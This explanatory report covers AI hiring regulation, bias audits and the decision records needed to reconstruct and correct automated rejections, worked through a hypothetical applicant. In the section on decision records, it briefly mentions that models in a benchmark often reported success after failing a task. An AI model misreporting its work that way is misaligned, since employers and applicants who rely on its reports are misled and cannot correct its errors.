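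Article 50 of the AI Act requires vendors to design chatbots and voice agents so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. An interviewer that introduces itself as an AI, as the one in PSG's trial did, would comply. But this rule does not require anyone to tell Rosa that another model will score the transcript.

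Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The recitals give automated recruitment without human intervention as an example. The exceptions are explicit consent, necessity for a contract and authorisation by law. Under the first two, the employer must let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

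A ranking can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if the company that produces it does not make the final decision. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply in hiring to a vendor whose scores determine which files a recruiter opens.

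### The United States

No federal law requires bias audits or general notice of AI in hiring, but employers must comply with discrimination law and a growing number of state rules.

California applies its existing discrimination law to hiring software. Regulations in force since October 2025 cover systems that assist human decisions as well as those that replace them, and they treat a vendor as the employer's agent in some circumstances. Employers do not have to test for bias, but good testing can help their defence and a lack of testing can count against them. *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the state's rules for employers as increasingly complex.

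From January 2027, separate rules under California's privacy law will require covered businesses to notify applicants before using software to make hiring decisions without real human involvement. Applicants will also be able to ask how the software was used and, with some exceptions, opt out. One exception is for businesses that let applicants appeal the decision to a human.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also give notice that they use AI. An older state law requires them to get an applicant's consent before using AI to analyse the applicant's video interview.

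Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, with duties for developers and employers to prevent discrimination, and later postponed it to 30 June 2026. The state appears to have replaced it with SB 26-189, a narrower law about notice, correction of data and human review, due to take effect in January 2027. Mills gives this bill number to a Connecticut law, apparently by mistake. The Connecticut rule that Mills describes has required employers since 1 October 2026 to disclose whether AI contributed to certain mass layoffs, and does not cover hiring.

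The federal government has turned against disparate impact (also called adverse impact) claims. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority. According to Mills, federal officials argued in a June 2026 memo that disparate impact enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so a memo cannot repeal it. States and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, as Mobley v. Workday shows. But federal investigators can demand records that applicants cannot get without a lawsuit, so their withdrawal from these cases makes a statistical pattern less likely to be discovered.

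### How the rules compare

| Rule | Software covered | Who has the main duty | Notice to applicants | Human review or appeal | Bias testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Scores and rankings that outweigh other criteria | Employer | Ten business days ahead | May ask for an alternative; employer may refuse | Yearly independent audit |
| UK data protection law | Decisions without meaningful human involvement | Controller, usually the employer | Yes | Right to human intervention and to contest | Regulator expects regular checks |
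| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions | Controller, usually the employer | Yes | Right to human intervention and to contest, with exceptions | No fixed test |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Systems for recruitment and selection | Vendor and employer | Yes | Oversight of the system; no general appeal | Vendor's own checks |
| California civil rights rules | Systems that make or assist decisions | Employer, sometimes the vendor | No general duty | No general right | Voluntary, but can be evidence |
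| Illinois | AI used in hiring | Employer | Yes | No general right | No audit, but discriminatory effects are illegal |

Adding a person to the process can reduce an employer's duties under the first three rules. New York's law may not cover a tool if a manager's opinion counts as much as the tool's score. In the UK and the EU, Rosa has a right to human intervention if nobody considered her file, but she may lose it if somebody did, however biased the advice that person received. The AI Act and the state discrimination laws still apply when a person makes the decision, which is the safer approach because reviewers readily follow software.

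The laws also protect applicants at different times. An audit can find a pattern before the next person applies, while an appeal can help one applicant whose file contains a mistake. Neither can replace the other. Rosa's record would still lack her payroll experience even if the software had a good impact ratio, and winning her appeal would not show whether the software ranks women too low.

### Should bias audits be mandatory?

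The main argument for mandatory audits is that adverse impact is visible only in data about many people. Applicants do not have this data, and reviewers see one file at a time. Employers have it but may prefer not to analyze it, because a bad result could help someone sue them. Companies can also keep voluntary tests secret, as in the Workday case, where attorney-client privilege protected the company's bias tests. A duty to publish prevents companies from releasing only favorable results.

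The cost of an audit is a serious objection for small employers, which may also have too few applicants for a meaningful calculation. In New York, employers can share an audit based on pooled data. This spreads the cost, but the result may not reflect a particular employer's job requirements, settings or applicants. It would make more sense for the vendor to pay for a broad test and for large employers to check their own selection rates as well.

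Another objection is that the required measurements are too narrow. A program that chose applicants by lottery would get impact ratios close to 1.0 in a large enough sample but be useless for hiring. New York's audit does not check whether the software recognises qualifications, invents facts or gives consistent answers. Adding age, disability and accuracy would help, but each addition raises the cost, and many applicants are reluctant to disclose a disability. A published audit can also falsely reassure readers who take a good ratio as proof that the tool works.

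Employers and vendors can also evade an audit requirement by how they define or configure a tool. A law that applied to every system that scores or ranks applicants would remove the incentive to adjust the official weights. It would cover some tools with little influence, but it would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could check whether the software produces a ranking without reconstructing how much each manager relied on it.

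New York's experience is weak evidence against audits in general, because the city hardly enforced its law. It also does not show that audits work, because the comptroller examined enforcement and did not measure whether hiring had become fairer.

The penalties show how much enforcement matters. The maximum is $500 for the first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use without a valid audit counts as a separate violation. A full year would cost at most $546,500 for one tool. If an audit cost $20,000 (an invented figure), an employer that cared only about money would skip it if the chance of receiving that maximum penalty was below about 3.7%. The chance may be lower than that if the regulator waits for complaints and loses three-quarters of the calls.

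## Records that let a hiring decision be reconstructed

A right to contest a rejection is of little use if the employer cannot find out how the rejection happened. Suppose Rosa, whom the agent team ranked 143rd, is rejected and asks why. HR can answer her only if the software stored enough information at the time.

### What a plain activity log leaves out

Business software usually keeps an activity log, which is a list of events and times. Rosa's might look like this:

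| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 May, 09:14 | Application 0387 received |
| 4 May, 09:15 | Extraction completed |
| 4 May, 09:16 | Score of 6.8 saved |
| 7 May, 15:42 | User HR-04 changed 480 applications to "not selected" |
| 7 May, 15:43 | Rejection emails sent |

HR can see from the log that the software scored Rosa within two minutes and that a colleague, HR-04, rejected her along with 479 other people. The log doesn't show which facts about her the software scored or which requirements it applied. It also doesn't show whether HR-04 opened her résumé, what the approval screen displayed, or whether HR-04 had permission to reject 480 people at once. Because the log doesn't identify the model that gave her a score of 6.8, HR could not test that model again.

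An engineer could use this log to find a step that crashed. In Rosa's case, every step ran normally, and the fault was in the information that one step passed to the next.

### The fields of a decision record

A decision record keeps that information as well as the events. In this example, Rosa stated in her résumé that she handled wages for 60 people, but the extraction agent wrote 6.

| Field | Entry in Rosa's record |
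|---|---|
| Source documents | The résumé file as she uploaded it, and the job posting she answered |
| Extracted facts and their locations | "Handled wages for 6 people" (page 1, line 14); payroll certificate, date unknown (page 2, line 3) |
| Job rules | Version 3: payroll experience required, with more points for larger payrolls; certificate from the past five years required; hospital experience preferred |
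| Model and prompt versions | The exact model release, settings and prompt for each agent |
| Agents' inputs and outputs | Everything each agent received and returned, including the score and its stated reason, "limited payroll experience" |
| Tool actions | The status change and the email, each with the request and the result |
| Permissions | The scoring agent could recommend; HR-04 could approve rejections |
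| Exceptions | An HR administrator, HR-01, waived the five-year limit on certificates |
| Reviewer's decision and reason | HR-04 approved the rejection without opening the résumé; reason: "outside top 20" |
| Times | When each step ran, when HR-04 opened the list and when HR-04 approved it |

With the location, HR can open page 1 of the résumé and find the error in seconds. Zhao and Wei recommend linking every extracted claim to a passage. Like evidence-first displays, these links don't help with omissions, which HR can find only by reading the whole résumé.

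The record needs the original file because a copy of its text may not produce the same result. Zhao and Wei cite a 2022 audit in which Alene Rhea and colleagues used material from 94 participants to test two commercial systems that predict personality. The results changed substantially with factors such as file format. Web pages are harder to preserve because their owners can edit them at any time, so a sourcing agent should store the date it read each page and, where the law allows, a copy.

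Storing each agent's input and output shows where an error began. If the extraction agent had returned 60 and the scoring agent had received 6, the fault would lie in the program that connects them. For tool actions, the record should include the response from the email or calendar system as well as the agent's report, because the models in *AutomationBench* often reported success after failing a task.

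A rank also depends on the other applicants. The employer therefore needs a record for the whole vacancy, with everyone's scores, the order on the recruiter's screen and the point where the recruiter stopped reading. If the system ranks people through small tournaments, the record should include the groups Rosa competed in. HR can use this information to investigate her complaint but generally should not send her other applicants' details.

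#### Why a waiver needs its own field

Rosa's certificate has no date, so the software cannot check whether it meets the five-year rule. HR-01 has waived that rule for every applicant because the training body stopped printing dates. If the software records "certificate requirement: met", a later reader will think someone confirmed the date.

The correct entries are a finding of "unknown" and a separate waiver stating who granted it, why, and which applicants it covers. Roy and colleagues point out that a waiver and a finding that the candidate is qualified can lead to the same decision for different reasons. If the record merges them, a reviewer cannot tell whether the candidate advanced because of her qualifications, a permitted exception or a mistake.

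Separate entries also let the employer count waivers. If managers waive the certificate for 10% of men without it and 2% of women without it, the employer has a problem that it could not see if its records marked every waived requirement "met". A waiver can be improper even when the person who granted it had permission to grant waivers.

### Why the stated reason may not be the cause

The scoring agent's reason, "limited payroll experience", fits the mistaken figure of 6, so the extraction error may have caused the low score. HR can't confirm this from the reason alone, because the model generated it as a plausible account of its answer and could have generated the same words if the score had actually depended on the résumé's layout or on Rosa's name.

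Roy and colleagues found new faults in the stated reasons whenever an attack reversed a decision, but they caution that a faultless explanation doesn't establish how the model reached its answer. They could check the reasons against the résumé and the rules, but not against the model's internal computation. An employer should therefore store the stated reason as one of the model's outputs, not as a finding about what caused the decision.

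A single rerun of the application proves little. The vendor may have changed the model, or the system may retrieve different passages about the job. Even if nothing has changed, the answer can differ, as Gao and Jiang found with borderline applicants. Roy and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero, and still repeated each call 20 times to allow for this variation. Rosa's original 6.8 may have been bad luck if the rerun gives 7.8, but getting 6.8 again would not rule out that the score rests on a false fact.

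Changing one fact and running both versions many times is more informative. Zhao and Wei propose a similar method for benchmarks, in which a researcher replaces one stage's output with a correct version and leaves the later stages alone. Suppose HR does this for Rosa, using the stored model version and comparing her with the score of 7.7 that took 20th place:

| Fact given to the scoring agent | Average score in 20 runs | Runs at 7.7 or above |
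|---|---|---|
| Wages for 6 people | 6.8 | 0 |
| Wages for 60 people | 7.9 | 15 |

These invented results would be good evidence that the error lowered Rosa's score and probably kept her out of the files the recruiter read. They would not prove what the model would have output on 4 May or rule out other influences, which HR could test by changing the name or the layout.

HR can now tell Rosa that the software misread the size of her payroll, that the correct figure would usually have put her in the top 20, and that a recruiter will read her application. If HR had relied on the stated reason, it would have falsely told her that she had limited payroll experience.

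### The handoff record proposed by Zhao and Wei

Zhao and Wei propose a more specific record for when software hands a case to a person. The software would have to stop and hand over the case when it is uncertain, when evidence for a mandatory requirement is missing, when sources conflict, or before any outside action it cannot undo. Rosa's undated certificate and the rejection email would each have triggered a stop.

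Besides the sources, filters and proposed action, the reviewer would see the other applicants the search had found, the uncertainty, and the model and prompt versions. Most of the stored fields match those in Rosa's decision record, but Zhao and Wei add three useful ones. "Entity resolution" records how the software established that all the material belongs to one person. "Required authority" records who may approve the action, which an auditor can compare with who did. "Recovery state" shows whether the software completed, reversed or only partly carried out the action.

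Storing these fields separately from the approval screen helps because the screen may not match what the software did. If HR-04's screen listed 480 rejections and the software sent 493, an auditor could find the difference only in the underlying record.

Nobody has tested this design in recruitment. Zhao and Wei describe it as an outlook and suggest comparing it with ordinary review, with the same amount of reviewer time for each. The comparison would measure decision and correction quality, delays, automation bias, appeals, and whether the software sends some groups to human review more often than others. The reviewing time could be a serious obstacle. If every rejection email counts as an irreversible action, someone has to review all 480 rejections, which would take 24 hours at three minutes each. An employer might respond by approving them in bulk, and the records would then show reviews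 that had hardly taken place.

### How long the law requires employers to keep records

Some laws set a minimum time for keeping records, while data-protection law limits how long an employer may keep personal data.

| Rule | Who must comply | Records | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Vendor | Automatic logs under its control | At least six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Employer | Automatic logs under its control | At least six months |
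| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Vendor | Technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| California civil rights rules | Employer | Applications, selection criteria and data from automated decision systems | Four years |
| GDPR, Article 5 | Controller, usually the employer | Personal data | No longer than the purpose requires |

The AI Act's rules for hiring systems apply from December 2027. Article 12 requires the vendor to build a system that can log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article lists what the logs must contain for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, but not for hiring systems. A vendor might therefore argue that a log much like Rosa's five-line example is enough.

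The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. The collective action against Workday covers applications since September 2020, and an employer that had deleted its logs after six months would have little evidence about most of them. Other laws can require or justify keeping logs for longer.

California's rule covers the data that went into an automated decision system and the results that came out. Employers must keep these records for four years from the date of the record or of the employment decision, whichever is later. Once someone files a complaint, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case is over. But the rule applies only to records the employer has created or received. It doesn't require software to record every prompt and intermediate output, so an employer could comply and still be unable to explain Rosa's score.

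The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping applicants' data. An employer may keep Rosa's file to deal with a possible legal claim, but it must justify how long it keeps the file and may collect only the data it needs. Zhao and Wei note, however, that the ICO's audit of UK vendors found some data being kept indefinitely. The GDPR also requires employers to be able to show that they follow its principles, which is difficult without records.

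Chinese law has a similar tension, according to Zhao and Wei. Privacy law generally requires the shortest necessary retention period, while recruitment platforms must keep information about their services for at least three years. Zhao and Wei recommend sorting records by purpose before setting a retention period for each kind. The hospital group could keep Rosa's full file until the time for complaints has passed, then delete her documents and contact details. It could keep the score, the outcome and the software version for longer, without her name, to monitor the system. Once it had deleted her documents and contact details, it could no longer correct an error in her file, so the retention period for full files has to be long enough for applicants to complain.

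Under the GDPR, an applicant can ask for a copy of her data and, if the decision was fully automated, for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In a 2025 case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that providing a complex formula does not satisfy the duty to explain. It suggested that a company could explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. HR's comparison of 6 and 60 provides that kind of explanation.

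### Who holds the logs

The record of the decision on Rosa's application may be split among several organizations. The hospital group has her application, the job rules and HR-04's approval. The vendor probably has the prompts, the extracted facts and the messages between agents. If the vendor rents its language model from another company, that company controls the model versions and may delete its logs on a different schedule. The AI Act requires vendors and employers to keep only the logs under their control, so both could comply without either being able to reconstruct the decision.

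The employer has to secure access to the vendor's records in its contract. The vendor should give every application one identifier that all the systems use, and let the employer export the complete record in a readable format. The contract should also require the vendor to give notice before changing a model or prompt and to keep the old version available long enough for comparison. When an applicant complains, the employer must be able to stop the vendor and its suppliers from deleting her data.

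When the contract ends, a vendor that acts as a processor under the GDPR must delete or return the personal data, unless the law requires the vendor to keep it. An employer that has not exported its records by then may lose the evidence for past decisions.

Vendors may object that this information is confidential. Participants in workshops held by the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, reported that vendors find it hard to inform buyers while protecting commercially sensitive information. The objection is reasonable for a model's internal parameters or training methods, but much weaker for the facts extracted from Rosa's résumé and her score, which the employer needs to answer her. A vendor could disclose a sensitive prompt only to an independent auditor, under a duty of confidentiality.

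### Using records to monitor the system

Rosa's complaint exposed one error, but most applicants never complain. The same records let an employer look for problems across many applications.

#### Checking rejected files

A reviewer can take a random sample of rejections and compare each original résumé with the extracted facts and the job rules. If 5% of a large set of rejections contain a serious error, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% do, a sample of about 300 is needed for the same chance.

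An employer can also review files that are more likely to contain mistakes, such as those just below the cutoff or with missing facts. This usually finds more errors per hour of review, but it cannot show how common errors are among all rejections, so the employer needs a random sample as well.

#### Override rates

An override occurs when a reviewer rejects the software's recommendation. If reviewers override 30 of 1,000 recommendations, the override rate is 3%. But if they opened only 100 of the files, they overrode 30% of the recommendations they examined. An employer would draw very different conclusions about the software from these two rates, and can calculate the second only with a record of which files reviewers opened.

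If reviewers suddenly override fewer recommendations, re-examining a random sample of those they accepted can help show whether the software has improved or the reviewers have stopped checking. The employer should also keep separate counts of applicants whom reviewers advance against the software's recommendation and those whom they reject against it, and compare the rates for different groups.

Overriding a tool's recommendations more often does not always improve hiring. Zhao and Wei cite a 2018 study by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li of 15 service-sector firms that used a job test. Where managers appeared to make more exceptions to the test's recommendations, the people hired did worse on average. The job test was a different kind of tool, but the result is a reason to check whether overrides improve decisions before rewarding reviewers for making them.

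#### How many applicants it takes to detect a change

Suppose the software used to put forward 10% of applicants and the employer wants to know whether a new version has reduced this to 8%. In small samples, a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The usual formula for the number of applicants needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

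Here p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.08. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. The calculation, 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004, gives about 3,200 applicants before the change and 3,200 after it.

At 500 applicants per vacancy, an employer needs about 13 vacancies to get 3,200 applicants under each version. About 64 of the 3,200 applicants under the new version would miss a place that the old version would have given them. Comparing two groups of applicants also requires 3,200 people in each group. If a fifth of applicants are older, the employer needs about 16,000 applications to include 3,200 from older people.

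Selection rates of 8% and 10% have a ratio of 0.8, exactly the four-fifths threshold. Rates of 40% and 50% have the same ratio, but detecting the difference takes only about 385 applicants per group because the gap in percentage points is much larger. Employers that select a small share of applicants will therefore find it hardest to detect a gap of this relative size.

The formula assumes that each applicant's result is independent of the others and that the two groups are otherwise comparable. If a recruiter always picks 20 people from 500, the overall selection rate stays at 4% however bad the ranking becomes, and only the rates for particular groups can change. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If nothing had changed, an employer that ran 12 independent monthly tests at the 5% level would still have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

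#### Repeat runs after a model change

An employer can often detect a change faster by running both versions on the same stored applications. Suppose the old version puts forward 50 of 500 people and the new version 40. If 14 people lose their place and 4 gain one, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 3% of the time. The employer needs 500 files for this test instead of 6,400, and can run it before the new version rejects anyone.

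The employer should also run the old version twice, to learn how many results change without an update. It has to check which candidates pass as well as how many, because Gao and Jiang found that two procedures with similar pass rates selected quite different people. Roy and colleagues recommend a new assessment after any change to the model, prompt, decision interface, screening rules or permissions, because any of these changes can alter the behaviour the employer approved.

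### Stopping and correcting a faulty batch

The error in Rosa's case may have affected other people. If HR finds that the extraction agent often drops the last digit of a number, it should first take away the software's permission to change statuses and send emails. The agents can still prepare drafts for a person to approve. HR should also suspend the automatic deletion of records to preserve the evidence.

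HR can then use the version field to find everyone whose application went through the faulty extractor. Suppose there are 1,700 people across six vacancies. HR can run a corrected extractor on their original files and compare the two sets of facts. If 240 people have a different number, the software rescores those 240 and a reviewer reads every application whose result could change. The check has to include applicants who advanced, because an error may have helped them.

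HR should add corrections to the record without overwriting the original entries. Otherwise nobody could later establish why the first decision was made. The software also needs a safeguard against repeating completed actions, or some applicants will receive a second rejection email.

Correcting the record does not always repair the harm. If the hospital group has not filled the payroll job, it can invite Rosa to an interview. If someone has already started work, it can only apologize and consider her for another vacancy. In either case, it must correct her profile in the database of past applicants, or a sourcing agent could use the figure of 6 again next year.

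Under the AI Act, an employer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights will have to suspend its use and inform the vendor and the authorities. A vendor that finds its system doesn't comply with the Act must correct, withdraw or disable it and tell the employers that use it. The vendor can fix the extractor for all its customers, but each employer has to find and contact its own applicants.

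### A public record and vendors' descriptions

The UK's Department for Education has published an unusually detailed account of a related system, which checks employers' apprenticeship adverts before they appear on a government website. The system does not evaluate applicants. The department used a government template that *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) describes as a framework for publishing information about algorithmic tools that affect the public. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in Government, 2025) explains that the government has since extended the requirement to use the template.

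Camden (2026) reports in *AI to vet apprenticeship vacancies for discrimination* that a system using GPT-4o will check 5,000 to 6,000 draft adverts a month for discrimination, missing information and spelling errors. It will rate each advert red, amber or green. People will review every red advert, half of the amber ones and a random 1% of the green ones. The department expects to save 40% of the cost of manual review.

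In a test on two and a half months of past adverts, the model flagged every advert that human reviewers had considered discriminatory and 16% of the others. This is limited evidence that the model reliably catches discriminatory adverts. Zhao and Wei point out that such cases are rare, that the record does not give their number, and that the correct answers came from human reviewers. If there were only ten discriminatory adverts, a model that misses 20% of such adverts on average would still catch all ten about 11% of the time. If the reviewers and the model both missed a discriminatory advert, the test would count that as a correct answer.

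The 1% sample may also be too small to reveal mistakes quickly. Suppose 4,000 adverts a month are green and 40 of these contain discrimination that the model missed. Reviewers would read a sample of 40 adverts, and in about two months out of three they would find none of the discriminatory ones.

These weaknesses are visible because the department published its sampling rates and test results. According to Zhao and Wei, the record also names the system's owner and describes its inputs, outputs, risks and what happens when it fails. An employer buying recruitment software could reasonably ask for the same information. But the record describes the system in general and predates its use. A company whose advert was held back could not use it to find out which phrase had caused the problem, so the department would still need a decision record for each advert.

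Vendors' descriptions tend to have the opposite strengths. Recruiterflow, a recruitment software company, gives an example in which recruiters see the evidence for each criterion, the date of that evidence and any missing information, and can make corrections. The example is closer to what HR needed for Rosa, but it describes a screen and gives no error rates. A screen can show the current evidence without preserving what it showed when the recruiter decided. Candidates in the example also receive a short notice about the use of AI and a way to request a correction. From such a notice, Rosa would learn that she could correct her data, but not that the software had recorded 6 instead of 60.

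Dayforce's report cards and Workday's lists of settings have the same limitation unless the vendor keeps dated copies. An employer can check whether the vendor does before signing a contract by submitting an invented application, asking the vendor to change a rule and a prompt a week later, and then requesting the full record of the original decision.
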